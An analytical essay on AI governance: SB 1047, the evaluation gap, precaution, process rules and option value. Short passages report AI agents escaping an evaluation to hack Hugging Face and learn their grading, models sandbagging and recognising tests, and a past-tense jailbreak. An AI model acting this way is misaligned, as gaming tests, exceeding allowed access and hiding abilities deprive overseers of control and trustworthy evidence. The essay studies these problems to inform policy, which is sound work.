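# Should AI rules wait for evidence from evaluations or come first?

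## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI can write rules before anyone can measure the risks well, or they can wait for better evidence and accept whatever harm occurs in the meantime. This choice mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the largest models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the catastrophic risks of such models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis.

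State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It targeted "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal in a person; or other harm of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It therefore addressed marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds to what people could already do without it.

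Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Most of these duties are process rules, which govern how developers work. The bill also included a substantive rule, which limits what may be built, released or done with a system. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

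Process rules need less evidence than substantive rules. An official can check whether a company filed its incident report without knowing how dangerous the model is, but nobody can apply a ban on "unreasonable risk" without some estimate of the risk. The shutdown duty is harder to classify because it required a feature of the system itself. The following year, a California State Assembly committee amended a narrower disclosure bill so that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

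The best-documented criticism of the bill's evidence came from Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy", that the bill relied on guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, that did not yet exist, and that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be used for, such as a trial of whether novices get further with a laboratory task when a model helps them than when they have only the internet. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight House Democrats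 from California, including Lofgren, made a similar case to Newsom a week after her letter. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

Newsom's own reasons only partly overlapped with these. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) returned the bill unsigned on 29 September, objecting that cost and computing power measure a model's size rather than its danger. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he presumably meant a study of where capabilities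 and risks are heading, though he did not define the phrase. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working on such an analysis with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others. He still supported some early action, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

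Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill was not grounded in evidence. In a press release on his California State Senate site, he said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Lofgren thought the federal government should handle the matter. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), a statement from the same day, she said that Congress and the administration were both moving on AI governance. Almost two years later, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described a Senate AI safety bill that was still in the works, so preferring a federal approach to SB 1047, whatever its merits, meant a long wait.

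### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this choice the evidence dilemma because policymakers who act too early risk ineffective or even harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and drew on more than 100 experts, recommends no particular policy. The dilemma arises because the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. Developers also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves, including their training data, safety problems that arose during development and internal test results.

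The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

SB 1047 shows how an early rule can become outdated. Its threshold was based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when they answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine thresholds based on training alone. A model just below the 10²⁶ threshold could become considerably more capable without crossing it. The bill's drafters anticipated part of the problem and directed a state agency to reset the computing figure by regulation, but the original number would have stood until January 2027.

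Companies also have to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government that requires conclusive evidence before it makes any rule is setting a stricter standard than these companies, which acted without proof of danger.

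Better tests would ease the dilemma, but how a system performs in today's pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap.

- Many tests do not measure what they claim to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Models can also do worse under test than they do elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.
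- Good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. When researchers trained language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.
- Testers cannot foresee every use. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

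Evaluations can therefore err in both directions. An inflated score can make a model look more capable than it is, and sandbagging can hide a dangerous ability. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so this part of the gap has been widening.

A model's measured safety also depends on the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of safety tests and finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points. If a law set a pass mark of, say, 90% and left the format open, the same model might pass or fail depending on which format the developer chose. The paper recommends that every safety evaluation report results from both formats. It also warns that testing a model on its own misjudges its safety when companies will deploy it as an agent, with software that lets it act.

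Some researchers are trying to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer simulates the conditions a model will meet, predicts before release how often it will misbehave, and later compares that prediction with what users encounter. This lets the developer find out whether the evaluation was accurate, which is an improvement on a score that nobody checks. The method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, because a faithful simulation may have to rebuild the outside systems the model reads and changes. It is also better suited to misbehaviour that is common enough to count, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate to compare with the prediction.

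This gives Lofgren's argument about SB 1047 some support. The bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models depended on reliable tests that nobody had, and two years of further work have not fully supplied them. But the evaluation gap also weakens the case for waiting for such tests, because some of the missing evidence can only be gathered once people are already using the system.

### The Collingridge dilemma

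David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can change a technology easily while it is new, but does not yet know its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, change is expensive and slow, because other technologies, businesses and habits have adjusted to the technology and would have to change with it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised choosing decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct.

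AI models can become entrenched quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that fixing a problem in one after deployment disrupts the services that depend on it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the extreme case because the developer cannot recall them.

The argument over SB 1047's shutdown requirement shows how an AI system can become entrenched. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren warned that entrepreneurs would not base their products on an AI system that its developer could switch off at will. This is a fair objection to the bill, because keeping a technology easy to change makes it harder for others to rely on. But once thousands of businesses have built on a model, shutting it down hurts all of them, and the pressure to leave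 it running grows.

AI makes one part of the dilemma worse. Collingridge assumed that a technology's effects become clear in time, even if too late to be of much use. With frontier models, developers may replace one generation with another that behaves differently before evidence about the first arrives. Regulators who wait may then have good evidence only about models that few people still use.

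### What "no evidence" can mean

Critics who said SB 1047 lacked evidence conflated three questions: whether a risk exists, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a given rule would reduce it. People on the same side of the dispute answered these questions differently, and the confusion contributes to a wider disagreement over what "evidence-based" AI policy should mean.

Lofgren and Newsom both asked for empirical grounding, but for different things. Lofgren wrote in her August letter that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, and she contrasted this with discrimination and misinformation, which were already doing harm. Newsom vetoed the bill she opposed, but he said he disagreed with people who see no problem to solve.

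Lofgren was right that evaluations were missing, but their absence does not show that the risk is small. A regulator can learn little from an unreliable test, whether or not it finds danger. Without a good way to measure the risk, everyone should be less certain, including people who are confident that disaster is coming.

Lofgren and Eshoo's best argument was perhaps that SB 1047 would do very little to stop anyone from building a weapon. If California restricted the release of open models, they wrote, developers could release them from another state and Californians could still download them. Even perfect evaluations would not answer this objection, because it concerns where the law applies. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal control of the physical tools that a weapon-maker needs instead. Measurement helps a great deal in choosing a rule, but such controls could reduce the danger even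 if nobody ever worked out how much a model contributes to it.

An evaluation can help show that a risk exists and how large it is, but governments need experience with rules to learn whether a rule reduces that risk. One way to get this experience is staged approval, in which permission starts narrow and widens or shrinks as evidence comes in. For example, regulators may require a company to test its self-driving cars with a human driver on board before testing them empty. Staged approval could let regulators learn from real use of AI while limiting how many people are exposed to it.

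Regulators in transport, finance and medicine have already given limited permission to products before establishing that they were safe or beneficial, and the records of those decisions are useful here. Road permits can show how much early trials prove about safety. Supervised trials of financial products can show whether regulators learn from them, and early drug approvals can show whether companies finish the required studies once the drug is on sale.

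## The arguments for waiting, for acting early and for rules that gather evidence

Almost nobody in this debate wants to exempt AI from the law. People who favour waiting usually want governments to rely on existing laws until someone shows that AI needs new ones. People who favour acting early think that proof may come only when the harm happens. Others would start with rules meant mainly to produce the missing evidence.

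### Waiting until the marginal risk is clear

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed the veto of SB 1047. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that every computer system already falls under policies that governments have worked out over decades. He says governments should depart from those policies only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. In December 2024, he thought the discussion of those risks still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals.

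Casado points to warnings that mostly did not come true. Many people called GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, but companies had since run much stronger models for years, and he thought the effect on security threats was minimal. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. His example of a real marginal risk is the internet worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Worms left the countries that relied most on computers more exposed than others, so governments had to change their security policy.

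Casado uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than most researchers do, to mean only a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental shift in policy. If a model doubled the number of people able to carry out a familiar kind of cyberattack, the increase would be a marginal risk under the usual definition but might not be under Casado's, because the kind of attack isn't new.

He also has a financial stake. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias", and that he should be a voice in the debate without driving it. His examples show that some early warnings were premature, but the harmlessness of GPT-2 is weak evidence about models that can do things GPT-2 could not.

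### Risk estimates without past data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the estimates of existential risk that people use to justify early action. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by reasoning from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on their own judgment, and their estimates differ enormously.

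In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while the most sceptical quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

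A good track record would not settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below a floor ε, say 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events the more accurate forecaster gains about ε per event under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting skill, so the average gain over all events is about ε². Scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). The gain is detectable only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts for a 1% floor. Under the Brier score, another common measure, the gain shrinks to about ε³ and the number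 of forecasts needed rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

Their conclusion is partly about legitimacy. They write that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants to restrict AI development must therefore justify the restrictions to the public, and cannot do so with these estimates. They still want governments to adopt policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

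One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they have no more past data to support that than anyone else has. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower point that a government should not base a burdensome rule on a figure like 3%.

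### Badly aimed rules and the fallback of existing law

The case for waiting also rests on the damage bad rules can do. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same two researchers, argues that people should demand a stronger justification for a policy if it restricts an activity because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. By this test, SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases needed a strong justification because it was precautionary and fell on developers rather than on the people who might misuse their models, although it did go through an elected legislature in the normal way.

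Their historical example is encryption software, which the US government once put under export controls. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The two expect limits on the spread of AI to fare no better. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core techniques of AI are widely known among developers, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to license releases and restrict open models.

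They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand an attack whatever its source. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and schools find security flaws in their software. Lofgren and Eshoo recommended similar controls on weapon-making tools in place of SB 1047. But a government that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience has neither if it doesn't fund resilience, and the essay concedes that governments have done little of this work. Even on transparency and auditing, where people with opposite views of AI agree, the two had seen no concrete federal action.

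Other writers worry that alarm leads lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) accepts that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and asks where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule applies there. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) responds to a breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It warns that self-serving hype about the breach is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

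If governments hold back from making new AI rules, existing law has to deal with any harm. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern transformative AI, attributes the purest version of this view to the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. It describes his "permissionless innovation" as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Casado's firm, a16z, argues similarly in *How Should AI Be Regulated* that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it, and that nobody should escape the law by blaming an AI system.

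That works reasonably well when a person uses AI to commit fraud, because prosecutors can charge the person, but less well when an AI agent does something that no human asked for. In a negligence claim, a victim usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from such agents. A victim might then recover nothing from a company that had taken reasonable care. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks that liability could restrain AI companies, but only after three changes to the law. In any case, a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed that amount.

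### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. That view was tested when hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other incidents came to light in the following weeks, including an attack on a software repository.

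In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They also admit that they trusted companies too much to take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures to prevent loss-of-control incidents. Among other things, they want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they favour standards for how the companies govern themselves.

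They still do not expect catastrophe. They describe the Hugging Face incident as mainly a security failure that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented, and they still want governments to deal with specific risks one at a time. They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because agents that slipped out of control were noticed and widely publicised while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

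Much of the argument for waiting depends on this hypothesis. If AI causes small harms well before it causes large ones, a government can wait for the small ones and learn from them with fairly little harm done. But waiting provides no warning if the first serious failure is also an enormous one. The evidence so far supports continuity, but it comes from a few incidents involving systems that were poor at hiding their behaviour. More capable agents might hide theirs better, and a period without incidents would then be weaker evidence of safety than it is now.

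The incidents also weaken the argument that governments should regulate how AI is used but not how it is developed. OpenAI's agents did damage during testing, before any customer could misuse them. Casado complained in 2024 that the evidence on marginal risk was hypothetical, but that complaint would be less fair today, at least for cyberattacks.

### Precaution and harm that cannot be undone

People who want to act before there is proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This version allows action under uncertainty but doesn't specify how much. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread in Wisconsin drew up a stronger version,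 which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under this version, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

The argument for acting early is most persuasive for mistakes that nobody can correct. Nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once it is released, whereas a government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary. The evidence that would end the debate is also a kind that nobody wants. An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that ideally we would never have evidence of an AI catastrophe, just as nobody wants to learn about nuclear winter by living through one.

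A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch. But there was specific evidence of danger, and managers overrode it. The example supports listening to warnings about a known fault more than it supports restricting a technology on general grounds.

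Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He mostly accepts the mild version but argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that demands long trials of a new drug protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for it. If the principle forbids every step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both regulating and doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they tend to notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and overlook the risks that precautions create.

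A rule that delays the release of a model good at finding software flaws may keep it from attackers, but also from engineers who would have used it to fix the flaws. Casado writes that AI already drives cars more safely than people do, and if he is right, holding such systems back leads to deaths they would have prevented. Anyone who proposes to restrict AI as a precaution therefore also has to count the benefits the restriction would prevent.

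Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can estimate its probability, he thought a government may reasonably guard against it without waiting for proof, as long as it considers the cost and the risks of doing so. Some of the fears about frontier models fit this description. His objection is also much stronger against a ban on release, which can deprive people of something valuable, than against rules that deprive users of very little, such as a duty to report a security breach.

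### Demanding proof in order to delay

Industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, according to *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that Casper and colleagues cite. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded biased science and then told governments it was too early to act, and the fights over acid rain and the ozone layer followed the same pattern. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign and later turned against it. He said the demand for scientific proof was usually "the first reaction of the guilty" and called it a formula for delay.

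To show how little the language has changed, the paper includes a quiz in which readers guess who wrote three passages. The passages come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the letter in which Lofgren and other House Democrats criticised SB 1047.

The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it proves less than the paper suggests, because an honest person who thinks the evidence is thin will sound much like a lobbyist who pretends that it is. The tobacco case also differs from AI because the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had reported as much in 1964. Much of the argument about catastrophic AI risk concerns evidence that no one has yet.

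Fossil fuels are a closer parallel. Oil companies misled the public about climate change while predicting severe harm in internal reports. AI developers similarly know things about their models that outsiders do not. This history supports forcing companies to disclose what they know more than it supports banning their products.

### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues centre their proposal on disclosure. They think a government that relies only on existing evidence will overlook certain problems because of who produces that evidence and how, though they do not oppose evidence-based policy.

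Companies choose what to reveal about their AI systems. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one. Researchers study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to insult a group of people, but much harder to detect the subtler associations it still makes when it describes them. Scores on many tests of harmlessness correlate with a model's general capability.

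The paper also looks at the researchers. AI research comes from a few countries, and its ideas of fairness may not suit a place like India, which has caste divisions and 22 official languages. One study of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Most computer science professors in another study had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Policymakers may have a similar bias. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined all 18 published reports by AI committees in US states and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks, which they often treated briefly.

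All of this suggests that the existing evidence understates the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor see the opposite bias. They write that people often go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both claims may well be true, since the first concerns company disclosures and benchmarks and the second concerns expert estimates of catastrophe. More independent evidence would help with either bias.

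### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can be a reason to regulate. Their argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, and process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance about AI risks may sometimes justify postponing a substantive rule, but it strengthens the case for process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making developers test, record and report.

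The paper proposes 15 objectives. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems. Most of the other objectives concern paperwork. Developers would register frontier models, describe what the models are for, assess their risks and pay an independent party to do the same. They would also report on security, computing power, shutdown procedures and effects after release. Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see an edited version. Courts could compare one developer's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are to protect whistleblowers, require reports of serious incidents and label AI-generated content. The paper describes all 15 as process rules, although labelling may not be one, because it changes the product's output.

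By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these objectives and partly adopted five by February 2025. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. No country had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

Written records matter so much in this scheme because lawyers often tell companies not to create them. An engineer's email about a dangerous design can help a victim win in court, as internal documents did in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the case about fires in the Ford Pinto. Companies therefore have a reason not to record dangers unless they are required to. If every developer must keep records that outsiders can read, each has a reason to look careful compared with its competitors. The records would also help the liability system, because victims cannot easily prove negligence without knowing what the company knew.

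The paper answers two objections. The first is that the rules would be too burdensome. The paper argues that they are generally much lighter than substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. The second objection is that reporting duties would lead to heavier regulation. The paper argues that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This second answer is good but incomplete, because policymakers can also misread accurate information, especially in the excitement after an incident.

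### How much process rules cost

When Casper and colleagues call one burden of process rules "practically negligible", they are referring only to a requirement that developers register any model above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Such a threshold will sometimes catch harmless models, and a few companies will fill in forms unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues say this hardly matters compared with the possible harms from AI to society as a whole.

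This is probably true of a registration form. But the comparison is too generous, because a rule's cost should be weighed against the harm that the rule itself prevents. Registration may cost little, but alone it prevents only a small part of the harm AI might do, and it achieves nothing if no official reads the forms.

The phrase also doesn't apply to everything on the list. An independent risk assessment takes expert staff, time and access to the model, and may delay a release. The paper gives no figures for this. The largest developers have volunteered for similar work, which suggests that they can afford it, but this is much weaker evidence about a smaller company just over the threshold. The records are also supposed to change developers' behaviour by exposing them to lawsuits and criticism, so the rules cannot have a strong effect while costing developers almost nothing. Governments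 would also have to pay for staff to check the reports. Narayanan and Kapoor blame "creeping proceduralism" for part of the US government's difficulty in getting things done.

Process rules can also miss the evidence they are meant to collect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether the Act would have required a report of the Hugging Face incident, and finds important limits in the reporting duty. It recommends interpreting the law according to its purpose so that similar incidents are reported. Overall, the claim of negligible cost is convincing for registration but unproven for audits and monitoring, which may well be worth the expense even if it is not negligible.

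### How far the two academic camps agree

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), in which 17 academics called for evidence-based policy during the fight over SB 1047. The academics argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They still wanted some early measures, including more transparency and early warning systems that would combine laboratory tests with real-world monitoring, and they suggested that a registry of capable models might help. They ended with four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances.

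Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". Nobody could say when researchers had reached them, and a published database of AI risks arguably already met the first one. An opponent of regulation could therefore keep asking for more research indefinitely.

The critics also objected that the article listed its authors' university posts but left out their business ties. By their count, five of the 17 had undisclosed industry positions. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the article's website added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. The critics replied, correctly, that the note still did not say what the affiliations were. Readers of a political recommendation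 should know who stands to gain from it. But a conflict of interest does not make the recommendation wrong, and this one included transparency requirements that could burden the authors' own companies. The critics also thanked two of the 17, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions, so relations were not entirely hostile.

In July 2025 all 17 published more specific proposals with three new co-authors, and this time they listed many of their company positions. They acknowledged that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and said policymakers should not remain idle while evidence was incomplete. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They also recommended that governments encourage testing before release, track harm afterwards and protect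 outside researchers who test models in good faith. Those researchers often have to get past a model's safeguards to see how dangerous it is, which can break the developer's terms of service and get them banned or sued.

By this point the two groups agreed on most of what governments should do first. Both wanted disclosure, outside scrutiny and reports of harm, and neither thought governments had to understand the risks before demanding information about them. But the larger group spoke of encouraging companies to test their models, while Casper and his co-authors would let governments require risk assessments. The larger group also put more weight on marginal risk, which Casper's group considers partly speculative for any future model, and warned against relying too heavily on computing power to decide which companies the rules cover. Casper's group accepts that computing power is a poor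 measure of danger, but sees no workable alternative until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

The larger group also proposed if-then protocols, which set out in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. Governments already use similar protocols in fiscal policy and disaster planning. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can still agree on what should happen if a test shows that it does. Transformer had noticed the same possibility in the 2024 blueprint, and added that people who want policy to follow the evidence should, if they are sincere, be willing to name the evidence that would change their minds.

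## When waiting is worth its cost

An if-then protocol is useful only if the evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. Economists have studied this condition since the 1970s, mostly in disputes about land and pollution, and can say fairly precisely what a government gains by delaying a decision and when it gains nothing.

### Option value and steps that nobody can take back

The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a tract of wild land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. Nobody knows what the wild land will be worth in the second period until that period begins.

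Suppose, with made-up numbers, that development will be worth 6 in the second period and the wild land either 0 or 10, with equal chances. On average the wild land is worth 5, so an owner who goes by averages develops it and gets 6. An owner who preserves it and waits for the news gets 10 half the time and develops for 6 the other half, which averages 8. The difference of 2 is the option value, what the owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known. In general, if W and D are the later values of the wild and the developed land and E stands for an average over what might happen,

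option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]).

This value is never negative, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. The owner should still go ahead if developing a period early brings in more than 2. Fisher also stresses that the option has value only because the owner learns something by waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

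In both cases doing nothing keeps the forest standing, so waiting is the cautious choice. With AI it usually isn't, because a government that does nothing lets developers release their models. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) analysed a case where the irreversible step is a failure to act, which they call a "sin of omission". A lake that takes in too many nutrients can lose its trout for good, because another species may replace them before the water recovers. A government that controls pollution can let it resume on learning that the lake was never in danger, but it can't bring back the trout if it waits and they disappear. Option value then favours early control. The release of an open-weight model is fairly close to this case.

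Rules can also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that policy costs, as well as damage, may be irreversible, and gives fishing boats as an example of equipment with only one use. A company that has reorganised its research around a licensing regime does not get the money or time back when the regime ends. Option value can therefore support either waiting for evidence or making AI rules first, depending on which mistake is harder to undo.

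### Whether expected learning justifies more caution

Both sides also appeal to future science. Some say we should hold off regulating because we will soon know more, and others say we should be careful until we do. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) test the second claim, which is one way to read the precautionary principle. They compare two societies that consume a good that may be toxic, where the harm depends on how much has built up over two periods. Both societies face the same risk, but scientists in one will learn more before the second period. The researchers ask whether that society should consume less in the first period.

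Better information will let the society adjust its later consumption, so it expects to be better off and can worry less now. But its later exposure will also depend on what it learns, which makes its future more variable, and people who face a more variable future tend to save.

Leaving irreversibility aside, Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike risk, and prudence measures how strongly they save when the future becomes riskier. If v is the utility people get from consumption, risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. For a common utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, and consumption c, these equal γ/c and (γ + 1)/c. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they leave open whether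 the condition holds.

Irreversibility also favors caution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the society could not reduce the toxic stock. With γ = 2, the two effects opposed each other, and more information sometimes raised consumption and sometimes lowered it.

Caution may still be right when γ is high, because the result only compares the two societies, and both may have good reason to cut back. But it does show that "we will know more soon" is a weak argument for caution unless some of the damage would be permanent.

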